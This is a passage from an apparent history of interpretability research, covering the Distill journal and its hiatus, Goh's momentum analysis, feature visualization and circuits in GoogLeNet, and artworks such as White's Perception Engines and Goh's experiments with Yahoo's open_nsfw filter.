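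Olah had a personal reason for wanting such a journal. In a farewell to the blog colah (2017), Olah described feeling insecure about a career that seemed to rest on "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning". Each of the blog's articles had taken 50 to 200 hours, and people had read them more than two million times. Yet explaining other people's discoveries felt secondary in a field that rewards new ones. Olah put $25,000 towards a prize for explanatory work.

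Two days after the launch, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) set out the argument in general terms. Programmers call it technical debt when they write code quickly and leave problems for later. Olah and Carter argue that researchers do the same when they publish ideas without digesting them, which confuses everyone who comes afterwards and wastes their time.

Their reasoning rests on a simple count. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to make the effort of understanding it. If the explanation costs a and each of N readers spends b, the total is

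a + bN

and the second term dominates once N is large. Olah estimated that an average post on the blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in all. The burden grows faster when researchers must all follow one another's work. Ten people need 10 explanations and 90 acts of understanding, while a hundred people need 100 explanations and 9,900 acts of understanding. Eventually nobody can keep up, and the field splits into specialities.

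This is an argument about incentives, and the essay doesn't measure how much time poor explanations waste. Olah and Carter also linked explanation to discovery, holding that a good explanation often transforms an idea instead of polishing it, and that people who can't explain something well often don't fully understand it. Distill went further on its front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, promising that new notations and visualizations would enable new discoveries.

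### A figure that corrected its author

The editors' best example came from Gabriel Goh's article about momentum, a standard way to speed up the training of neural networks. In an August 2018 editorial, Distill (2018) reported that Goh had found gaps in a mental model by turning it into a working interface. In particular, momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways".

If f(w) is a network's error with weights w, ordinary gradient descent takes a training step of size α down the slope:

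w ← w − α∇f(w)

In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Goh (2017) studies a bowl-shaped f that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepness in each direction is a number λ, called an eigenvalue, and the set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. Along the right axes, the directions don't affect one another, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom in each direction by |1 − αλ|. Progress is fast if this factor is 0.5 and very slow if it is 0.99. A larger α speeds up progress in the shallow directions, but if αλ exceeds 2 in the steepest one, the program overshoots by more each time.

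Momentum adds a running memory of past slopes, z, which fades by a factor β at each step:

z ← βz + ∇f(w)

w ← w − αz

The usual story compares this to a heavy ball rolling downhill. Goh's interactive figure breaks the error into three directions, with λ equal to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and readers can move sliders for α and β and watch each part shrink. With momentum, two numbers σ control the speed in each direction, and they are the solutions of

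σ² − (1 + β − αλ)σ + β = 0

When (1 + β − αλ)² is less than 4β, the two solutions are complex numbers of equal size. Their product is always β, so each has size √β, regardless of the step size or the steepness. With β = 0.81, for example, the long-run factor is 0.9 in all three directions, and doubling the step size doesn't change it.

| Steepness λ | No momentum, α = 1.5 | No momentum, α = 3 | β = 0.81, α = 1.5 | β = 0.81, α = 3 |
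|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 (never settles) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

This is the flattening that the editors mentioned. At α = 1.5, momentum slows the steepest direction from 0.5 to 0.9, although the rolling-ball story suggests that it makes everything faster. The method is still faster overall because the shallowest direction limits the whole process, and momentum cuts the number of steps that direction needs to get within 1% of the bottom from about 305 to about 50.

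In a footnote, Goh calls the result surprising and mistakenly gives the size as 2√β. For β = 0.81 that would be 1.8, and the program would never settle. A later post on ICLR Blogposts, a blog for machine learning researchers, derives √β and calls it "nothing short of magical".

The claim is checkable and correct, at least for bowl-shaped functions. The error surface of a real neural network is more irregular, though Goh notes that momentum causes similar oscillations there. The claim was not new to the field, since Goh drew on earlier papers for much of the analysis. The figure was useful to its maker, who had to compute what happened at every slider position and could not show only the cases that fitted the familiar explanation. The account comes from editors with an interest in the journal's success, but the mathematics makes it plausible. Design was also part of the process, as Carter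 completely redesigned many of Goh's original widgets.

### Editing in public

Distill judged submissions on whether they advanced the research community's discussion, communicated exceptionally well and reported their results honestly. Reviewers worked on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code, and the journal published their reviews with each article. An anonymous reviewer found two substantial errors in Goh's manuscript, and a reader later corrected one of its equations.

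By August 2018, Distill had reached over a million readers with only 12 papers. Some articles linked to notebooks with runnable code, so readers could repeat an experiment or start a new one. By then, more than 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to them.

In a 2024 postscript to the 2011 essay, Victor recommended Distill but complained that people now used "explorable explanation" for any article with interactive pictures. Almost all such articles are lessons, whereas Victor had wanted arguments that readers could rebut by changing the assumptions. Goh's article is an excellent lesson, but its sliders let readers explore a result that is already proved, so it is not the kind of argument Victor wanted.

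### Criticism of the journal

Expectations for *Distill* were high at its launch. In a 2017 post in the journal, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, imagined articles in which users would change models and test their own hypotheses. He added that "one day, perhaps," people would do exploratory research inside them. Fifteen months later, the publishing executive Kent Anderson counted ten pieces, only one of them from 2018, and judged that the project was losing momentum.

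Anderson's 2018 essay in The Scholarly Kitchen, *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, was mainly about Distill's independence. Of 26 authors, Anderson counted 21 as Google employees and 12 as editors of the journal. The 12 were three people counted once per article: Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after publishing there, once. Google owned the web address, and Anderson could find no evidence for the claim at launch that Distill was "an independent organization". The editors did not answer Anderson's emails. Anderson was tempted to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", but thought it had some interesting elements.

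Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen largely speaks for publishing companies and that people already took Distill seriously. That may be so, but a journal that people take seriously can still have a conflict of interest.

Two months after Anderson's essay, the editors conceded part of the problem. Conflicts of interest were common because few people had all the necessary skills and many of those who did knew one another. The editors introduced a new procedure for these cases. When an editor had a conflict, a researcher at arm's length from the authors would serve as "acting editor", and the journal would publish that person's name. The procedure addressed who accepted an article but not Google's role.

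By 2021, Distill's editors were defending the journal's practice of publishing their articles. They argued that its founders were the most eager to write in its style, and that some authors had become editors only later. The editors had also held back several of their own articles to avoid criticism, even though they thought readers would have benefited.

The most damaging problem was the time each article took. Distill told authors that an article often took more than 100 hours. Few researchers could also design, so the editors helped with diagrams and prose, and in 2018 they estimated that this took them 20 to 80 hours per article. They were volunteers with full-time research jobs. They also had to decide whether to accept work they had helped to improve, which made reviews slow and indecisive, so they ended the mentoring policy that year.

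### The hiatus

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause that might become indefinite, and the pause did become indefinite. Several volunteers had burned out. The editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article themselves, and constantly felt they were falling short as a result. They wanted to mentor authors but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write for the journal while keeping it independent.

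The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's founding theory, that explanations and visualizations would earn academic credit if a proper journal published them, and that more people would then make them. After four years they thought that open-minded institutions valued good work wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill the work required, rather than a lack of places to publish.

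That explanation fits the hours they reported. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, gives it some support by also describing the form as difficult and costly to produce. The editors did not compare the careers of authors with and without a Distill paper, so their view of academic credit is based only on experience. They left the journal's page template free for anyone to use and advised most authors to publish interactive articles on their own websites.

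## How dream-like images became a research method, 2016–2021

A DeepDream picture is poor evidence about any particular part of a network because the program amplifies a whole layer at once. A dog's face in the clouds could come from one channel or from dozens together. In *Feature Visualization* (Distill, November 2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the same kind of optimization to study one channel at a time, and worked out how to keep noise from overwhelming the images. Over the next four years, they and their collaborators used the pictures first to label parts of a network and then to interpret its weights.

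### Choosing what to amplify

A layer's activations form a block of numbers, one for each position (x, y) and channel z. The researchers separated five things that a program can maximize:

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | the activation at one position x, y in channel z |
| Channel | the activations of channel z at all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | the squares of all activations in the layer |
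| Class score | the score for class k before softmax |
| Class probability | the score for class k after softmax |

The researchers made most of their pictures with the channel target. The two class targets, the score before softmax and the probability after it, can produce different pictures. Suppose a network knows only two classes, bell pepper and lemon, and gives each a score of 2, so softmax makes each 50% likely. A program can raise the probability of "bell pepper" to 88% by lowering the lemon score to 0, without adding anything that looks like a pepper. This may be why maximizing the score before softmax gave better pictures, but the researchers also considered that softmax might simply make the optimization harder, and they did not settle the question.

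### Where the noise comes from

The researchers didn't fully understand why optimization without constraints produces so much noise, but they traced part of the problem to the way networks skip pixels. GoogLeNet's first layer moves its 7-by-7 window two pixels at a time. Away from the borders, a pixel falls inside 9, 12 or 16 windows, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. A pixel inside more windows affects more activations, so optimization changes neighbouring pixels by unequal amounts, and a checkerboard pattern builds up.

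Regularization counters this, and the researchers sorted the methods into three families. One of them, frequency penalization, discourages fine detail. A typical penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3 and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The second row is a clean edge but is still penalized, so this method weakens real outlines along with the noise. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

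Mike Tyka tried a bilateral filter instead, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour and so leaves edges sharp. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), posted three weeks before the Gray Area exhibition, Tyka named Audun Øygard and the artist Kyle McDonald among the first to use filters for this purpose. Three of Tyka's pieces at Gray Area used the technique.

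Transformation robustness extends DeepDream's random shift by also randomly rotating and resizing the image before each step. For *Feature Visualization*, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It did this before each of 2,560 steps, compared with 40 in a default DeepDream run.

The third family, learned priors, uses a second model, such as the generator Nguyen and colleagues describe, trained on real images. The results look almost photographic, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Olah and Mordvintsev's team avoided generators for this reason.

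### Adjusting waves instead of pixels

The researchers considered their biggest technical contribution to be a different way of taking each step. One can describe a picture as a list of pixels, or as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make one side brighter than the other to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The description in waves is called the Fourier basis. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The researchers built this into the image x:

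x = Σ s_f c_f w_f

The sum runs over all frequencies f. Each w_f is a wave, c_f is the number the program adjusts, and s_f is a fixed scale, large for broad waves and small for fine ones. Suppose the scale is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. The program multiplies by the scale once when it computes the gradient for c_f and again when it turns c_f back into an image, so a plain gradient step changes the fine wave only a hundredth as much as the broad one. Adam, the step rule the researchers used, evens out the gradient entries, which brings the ratio closer to a tenth. The researchers made a similar correction for colour, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

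This change affects which image the program reaches, but not which images activate the channel most. The researchers didn't know whether it only saved time or was also a hidden form of regularization. Ordinary optimization kept improving for as long as they ran it, which suggests it was just slow. But the new method seemed to reduce noise even without any other constraints. In either case, the look of these pictures depends a good deal on choices unrelated to GoogLeNet.

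Much of the recipe came from making pictures. Mordvintsev had earlier found that evening out the coarse and fine parts of the gradient changed the images dramatically, and Olah then worked out what this meant mathematically. The random shift came from DeepDream. Tyka's filter had less influence. The 2017 article describes it as a slight improvement on blurring, and the standard recipe for the article's own pictures doesn't use it.

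### Several pictures of one channel

One optimized picture shows one kind of input that activates a channel, and there may be others. Mordvintsev introduced a way to find them, the diversity term, and Olah refined it using an idea from style transfer. The program makes several pictures at once. For each of them, it computes the Gram matrix G, the table of channel pairs that Gatys and colleagues used to describe a painting's style. It then compares every picture a with every other picture b:

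C = − Σₐ Σ_(b≠a) [ vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) ] / [ ‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖ ]

vec(G) is the matrix written as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Four pictures make 12 ordered pairs, so C is −12 if all four have the same texture and 0 if no two overlap. The program maximizes C together with the channel's activation, so it searches for pictures that differ from one another but all activate the channel.

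Because the Gram matrix ignores position, the program can't satisfy the term just by drawing the same dog's head in four different corners.

The researchers read unit 143 as a detector of fur texture rather than dogs' heads mainly because of the pictures without eyes. A channel that responds strongly to fur without eyes can't depend on eyes. An eye in one of the pictures would have proved little, because the researchers note that the diversity term can add unrelated details such as eyes.

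For another channel, the term produced images of several kinds of ball, which still fit one description. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, however, it produced images of cats, foxes and cars. The researchers took such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

The researchers explored combinations of neurons, which they called directions, as an alternative to single neurons. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for example, gave a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations also often seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons. The researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to find the meaningful combinations.

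### Pictures as labels

An appendix to *Feature Visualization* has pictures for every channel in GoogLeNet. In Google's announcement of the article, the researchers described a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used the pictures in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, whose interactive figures identify each channel by its picture instead of a number.

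When readers point at part of a photograph of a Labrador retriever, they see pictures representing the channels most active there, which might show a floppy ear, a snout or fur. The researchers called this a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to differ in how droopy and long the ears are, and the word "ear" would hide those differences. Another figure divides the photograph into a grid and fills each cell with a picture generated from all the activations at that position. The cells are larger where the activations are stronger.

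A channel can be very active without affecting the label. To estimate its effect, the program multiplies the activation a by the rate at which the class score changes with it:

contribution = a × ∂(score)/∂a

If a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and each extra unit raises the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.5, its estimated contribution is 2. The estimate is exact only if that rate is constant from 0 to 4, which it may not be, because many layers separate the channel from the score.

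A layer also has too many neurons to show one by one. The program therefore arranges their activations in a table V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates V as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, which contain no negative numbers. W records where each group of neurons is active, and H records which channels belong to each group. This reduces tens of thousands of neurons to a handful of groups, but the groups have to be computed again for each photograph.

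*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a section on whether these figures can be trusted. The researchers worried that a channel might not mean the same thing in every photograph and that methods for estimating contributions were unreliable, though they thought the estimates were sound between neighbouring layers. They also warned against training a model until its interface looks right, because the model could then mislead the interface's users. Their evidence that the pictures were accurate came from their own inspection of GoogLeNet, and experiments with human participants came later.

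Design was a large part of the work. Mordvintsev built the first of these interfaces in 2015, and Arvind Satyanarayan made most of the final ones, with extensive design input from Shan Carter. In the announcement, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) described the research as a continuation of the work behind DeepDream, which by then had grown into "a small art movement".

Google released the Lucid library at the same time, with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the figures in a web browser. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of it, and Olah and Satyanarayan noted that it could also make more artistic DeepDream images. Researchers still use its descendants. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, and found that its copy of GoogLeNet differed slightly from the original in one type of layer. The difference changed the model's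 behaviour significantly, so Gorton submitted a correction.

### The activation atlas

Semantic dictionaries explain one photograph at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of a whole layer, built from a million ImageNet photographs. The researchers recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each photograph, which gave them a million lists of several hundred numbers. They used UMAP, which lays out high-dimensional data on a flat page, to place similar lists near one another. They then drew a grid over the page, averaged the lists in each cell and generated a picture from each average. They labelled each cell with the class whose score its activations raise most.

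In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads fill the top left, followed below by fur, legs, sandy ground, beaches and open water. The people on the other side of the map have uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspected reflects the training photographs. The map's layout depends partly on the UMAP settings and the size of the grid cells, and averaging can hide features. Ars Electronica has also presented the atlas to the public at its center in Linz, and describes it as a collection of the visual data that the network uses to recognize things.

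The researchers also compared pairs of classes, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark". They picked out the activations relevant to the two classes and arranged pictures of them by which class they favoured. One picture on the shark side looked like white teeth and a pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball, and it supported "baseball" more than any other class. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify it as a shark. Pasting in a small baseball did change the label to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball".

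They found other candidates in the same way. A round, shiny shape associated with "steam locomotive" also supported "scuba diver", apparently because it resembles an air tank. Noodles were more strongly associated with "wok" than with "frying pan", but pasting them into a picture of a frying pan had a weaker effect.

Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten such patches, each set on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted to change. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 40% of the photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether it worked only by covering part of the animal.

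This is a much stronger result than the dumbbells of 2015, because the researchers derived a surprising prediction from a picture and tested it on thousands of photographs. They acknowledged that they had tested only one network, that many pairs of classes suggested no such patch, and that patches optimized by computer work far more reliably. The success rates also don't show that the stitching was responsible, because a baseball is also white and round. Pasting in a plain white ball would have been a useful comparison.

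### From pictures to weights

The baseball test showed that GoogLeNet confuses two things, but not how its layers produce the confusion. To find out, researchers had to look at the weights, and the pictures helped them keep track of what each weight connects. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described feature visualizations as "variable names". Code is easier to follow when a variable is called "is_curve" instead of "4b:409", and a picture of a curve helps researchers identify a channel in the same way. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) similarly compares a network's weights to the instructions in a compiled program.

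Distill published this work as a series called Circuits. The introductory article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), claimed that networks consist of understandable features, which are neurons or directions; that weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The researchers called these three claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

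Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that seemed to detect curves. Each responded to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Because curves are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, the researchers could test this interpretation unusually thoroughly, and they offered seven kinds of evidence for it.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) used both generated images and photographs to study neurons that respond to curves. Images optimized to activate these neurons always showed curves, even with a diversity term that pushed the images to differ from one another. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons, 3b:379. The patches with the strongest activations were reliably curves. But strong activations are rare,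 and once the researchers allowed for this, most of the patches Cammarata had labelled as curves activated the neuron only weakly or not at all. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for about 55% of the neuron's average output.

The researchers attributed much of the mismatch to labelling errors. They generated pictures of the earlier activations that had influenced the neuron, and these often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They concluded that the neuron was better than a person at spotting such curves. They may be right, but the pictures came from the network itself, so they aren't independent evidence that the photographs contained curves.

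Drawings gave a cleaner test because the researchers knew exactly what was in them. Simple curves drawn at the right angle produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Corners produced weaker activations, which rose as the researchers rounded them off. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. When the researchers rotated photographs, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose.

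The remaining evidence came from the weights. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. This grid combines two steps of the network's arithmetic, omitting the step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the simpler detector had the same angle as the curve detector it fed into, Olah and colleagues found positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights.

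For example, if the weights are 0.2 along the curve and −0.05 elsewhere, and the simpler detector has an activation of 1 at five positions along the curve, the weighted sum is 1. If all five positions are off the curve, the sum is −0.25, which the network replaces with zero. The later neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. The weights from detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the whole curve, so those detectors suppress the response. In the following layer, the channels that use the curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals.

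Olah then set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers by hand, using a small Python program. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the result with GoogLeNet's own curve detectors, and the two respond similarly to drawn curves across a range of sizes and angles. The handmade version performs less well on varied colours and textures. The reconstruction is still the most convincing of the seven arguments, because a wrong account of the weights would probably not have produced working curve detectors.

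None of this shows how much the curve detectors affect GoogLeNet's labels, the kind of claim Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to test. The team came closer to such a test with another circuit, in which GoogLeNet processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate, mirrored pathways. In the 2020 talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

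The team also used pictures to find unexpected features. One family of neurons, which confused the researchers at first, responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. By 2020 the researchers judged that they understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The evidence that other networks contain the same features was still anecdotal, though curve detectors had appeared in all four classifiers they compared.

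Other researchers adopted the approach. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the Circuits articles "a promising template". In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a later study of whole categories, vision scientists reported that a typical circuit needed only 5% of the network's connections to reach 85% of its original score. This supports the idea that a small part of a network can account for much of its performance on one category.

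### Neurons with several meanings

Unit 55 remained a problem because it was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was responding to a subtle property that cats and cars share, because the generated pictures showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

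A circuit that detects cars suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One GoogLeNet layer has a car neuron that responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers called this superposition and proposed that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

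In a simplified example of superposition, neuron A responds to dogs facing left and neuron B to dogs facing right, each with an activation of 1, while a car gives both an activation of 0.7. A later neuron adds the two activations and subtracts 1. It gets 0 for one dog and 0.4 for a car, so it detects cars even though no earlier neuron is reserved for them. But it gets 1 for two dogs facing each other, a stronger response than it gives to a car. Superposition works well only if the features that share neurons seldom appear together.

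The ideas of features as directions, circuits and superposition transferred directly to language models, and they influenced later research on those models more than the pictures did. Feature visualization relies on changing pixels by small amounts, which can't be done with words, so it doesn't transfer directly to text. Researchers began training sparse autoencoders on language models to separate features that share neurons. Anthropic publishes a continuing series of papers on language models called the Transformer Circuits Thread. Olah co-wrote one of them, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how a language model performs a counting task.

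Gorton later applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues had written in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors cover every angle, but the measurements in *Curve Detectors* showed gaps, two of them large. The researchers had partly attributed the gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton used an autoencoder to find new curve features that fill several of the gaps. The autoencoder also split one double-curve neuron into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. Gorton called the paper a very early report and did not systematically test how typical these examples were.

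## Artworks that probe image classifiers and their training data, 2016–2020

While the Distill researchers were studying the channels and weights inside GoogLeNet, several artists were studying classifiers by feeding them pictures and looking at the labels and scores that came back. The artists wanted to know what a label such as "tick" or "unsafe" covers, and in one case who had chosen the labels.

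### A drawing program steered by classifiers

Tom White's series Perception Engines consists of simple ink prints, each designed to make classifiers report a particular object, such as a cello, an iron or a hammerhead shark. White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, describes the process, and Wyse (2019), in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, gives an outside account of it. It works as follows:

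1. A program draws a random arrangement of curved lines and blobs.
2. Several classifiers trained on ImageNet score the drawing for the chosen label.
3. The program searches at random for a better drawing, by varying where the strokes go, how thick they are and what colour of ink they use. In its simplest form, a random search makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises and otherwise undoes it.
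4. White prints the finished drawing, photographs the print and runs the photograph through classifiers, including some that had no part in making it.

Like activation maximization, the program changes a picture to raise a score, but it can't adjust individual pixels, so it can't produce the fine noise that the Distill researchers had to suppress. It also has far fewer numbers to adjust. A drawing of 20 strokes, each described by eight numbers, would have only 160, while activation maximization on GoogLeNet adjusts 150,528. With so few numbers, a random search is practical even without gradients.

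White uses several classifiers so that the drawing doesn't just exploit the quirks of one. If the program averages the scores of K classifiers, its goal is

d* = argmax over d of (1/K) Σₖ fₖ(r(d))

where d is a list of strokes, r(d) is the picture they make, and fₖ is the score that classifier k gives the chosen label. Suppose one drawing scores 0.99 on one classifier and 0.01 on five others, while a second drawing scores 0.6 on all six. The averages are 0.17 and 0.6, so the program keeps the second drawing.

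White took the idea from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. People often can't see the changes, and the same picture can cause errors in several networks. White dropped the requirement that the changes be small and let the program draw anything its strokes allowed.

### How well the drawings transferred

White made the tick print using six classifiers (Wyse says four), then tested a photograph of it on those six and seven others. All 13 gave it very high scores for "tick". InceptionResNetV2, one of the seven, scored it higher than all 50 tick photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which is set aside for checking classifiers.

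The paper's strongest result is that the effect transferred to networks with different designs. The effect also persisted when the images were printed in ink and photographed, which it probably would not have done if it depended on exact pixel values. The comparison with the 50 photographs is less impressive than it sounds, because White's program, unlike the photographers, searched for a high score.

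All 13 classifiers were trained on ImageNet, however, so they may have picked up the same accidental cues. Four different classifiers also labeled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, although a feeder does not depict a hummingbird even abstractly. Networks trained on the same photographs can therefore agree that an image shows a tick without having learned what a tick looks like.

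White partly addressed this with a drawing of an eye, for which White trained classifiers on a separate collection of more than a thousand photographs of eyes. White then showed the drawing to Google's commercial image-labelling service without knowing what data it had been trained on. The service returned labels including "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This is good evidence that the method can work beyond ImageNet, although it comes from a single drawing of a very common subject.

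### Whether people see the same thing

To test whether people could also recognize the drawings, White surveyed 12 students who were unfamiliar with the research. For each of four pairs of drawings, they chose a word from the same list: chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish. Every student matched every pair correctly. White took this as support for the idea that the drawings trigger visual representations shared by people and machines.

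The students weren't just guessing. Someone who guessed, using each word once, would get all four right one time in 24, and 12 students would almost never all do so. But they all judged the same eight drawings, so the survey is better evidence about those drawings than about the method. White tested only four of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's competition. If the method produced recognizable drawings for only half of the categories, four chosen at random would still all be recognizable one time in 16.

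Vincent (2018) reported in The Verge that White sets the colours and line thickness at the start and rejects prints that aren't aesthetically pleasing. White may well find recognizable prints more pleasing, in which case some of the agreement between people and networks comes from his selection.

The multiple-choice format made the task even easier. A starfish has five arms and a tripod has three legs, so a student could pick the right word without being able to name the drawing unprompted. Wyse was more cautious, writing that people can sometimes identify the label, or can at least see what might have led to it once they know what it is.

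Even if people could name every drawing, they and the classifiers might recognize it in different ways. A student might recognize a starfish by its outline, while a classifier responds to its colour. A better test of shared representations would be to change the outline and colour separately and compare the mistakes that people and classifiers make.

White's evidence supports a narrow claim, that classifiers trained on similar photographs share some visual patterns and that people recognize some of those patterns too. Some of White's other prints count against a broader claim. For one series, White replaced the ImageNet classifiers with a network that detects adult content. Artnome (2018), an art and technology blog, describes a resulting print that looks "adult" to a network but innocuous to a person. Fabian Offert and Peter Bell later used the term "perceptual bias" for the gap between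 how people expect a vision system to represent the world and how it does. The exhibition text for White (2023), in *Perception Engines*, presents the images as abstract for people but meaningful to machines, which is nearly the reverse of the 2019 conclusion. White later returned to how machines see in *Atlas of Perception*, which Elliott (2025) covers in an interview in *Reprogramming Sensory Habits*.

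### An argument about the origins of art

Owain Evans, then at Oxford, used White's prints as evidence about human art. In *Sensory Optimization*, Evans (2019) asks how people can recognize a horse or a duck in a stylized picture from a distant culture. He argues that their ordinary ability to recognize objects is enough, without an innate instinct for art or knowledge of its conventions.

The question is hard to study because almost everyone grows up among pictures. In the 1960s, two professors kept their son from seeing pictures until he was 19 months old, apart from some brief accidental exposure. He recognized the first line drawings he was shown. Evans proposed that a network trained on photographs of objects is a similar case. If it can generalize to art, then understanding art may not require a special faculty.

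Evans's evidence comes from feature visualization, which can exaggerate an object's features much as a caricature does, and from style transfer. Evans calls the combination "sensory optimization" and counts White's prints as an example because they get very high scores with only a few strokes of ink. People can't compute gradients, but they can make a mark, look at it and try again, and learn from earlier artists.

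This shows at most that art could have arisen in this way. Evans acknowledges that ImageNet contains a little art, for example on jigsaw puzzles and books, and that photographs are already flat, framed and processed for human viewers. The most direct test is whether such networks recognize things in pictures that people have made, and the evidence from that test was weaker. An object detector called YOLO did fairly well on European paintings but substantially worse than people did. When Evans ran a later version, it labelled painted people "stop sign" and "frisbee". White's prints can't make up for this weak evidence, because the program selected drawings by their classifier scores.

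### What a content filter counted as safe

Two years before White's series, Gabriel Goh, who later wrote Distill's article on momentum, examined an adult-content filter called open_nsfw. According to Active Archives' *NSFW "dreams"* (2016), Yahoo released the filter in September 2016, and Goh published his experiments in October. The network gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pictures less suitable for viewing at work.

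For *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, Goh used the kind of image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had developed, with a program that adjusted the generator's input code to make the filter's score as high or as low as possible. The high-scoring pictures were sexually explicit, as Goh expected. Goh had also expected "safe" to mean only the absence of adult content, but the low-scoring pictures consistently showed pleasant countryside with hills and streams.

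The filter's last step makes this possible. It has one output neuron for adult content, with activation n, and another for safe content, with activation s. Softmax combines them:

score = eⁿ / (eⁿ + eˢ)

As with the bell pepper and the lemon, changing one activation is enough to change the score, which falls when s rises even if the evidence of adult content stays the same. Goh thought the filter had probably learned to associate scenery with safety from the safe examples in its training set, and considered this a fair rule of thumb because adult pictures rarely have such backgrounds.

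What the second output responds to is more interesting than its existence, since any network that uses softmax to choose between two classes has two such outputs. Offert concluded that Yahoo's model contained a very specific notion of "safe", while Yahoo warned in the documentation only that the definition of "not safe" was subjective. Yahoo had not released the training pictures, so outsiders couldn't check where that notion came from.

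The generator may also have influenced the result, since Goh's method can show only pictures the generator can make. But Goh's random pictures from the same generator looked mostly like abstract art, which suggests that the filter was responsible for the countryside. Comparing the filter's scores for the same adult content against different backgrounds would have settled whether scenery can mislead it.

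Goh also combined the filter with a network that recognizes places. The resulting beaches, canyons and towers look innocent at first, but many score close to 1 on the filter, and Goh found the adult forms impossible to overlook once noticed. People saw nothing improper in White's print, but Goh knew what the filter was built to detect and may have found suggestive shapes more easily than an unprepared viewer would.

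### ImageNet Roulette

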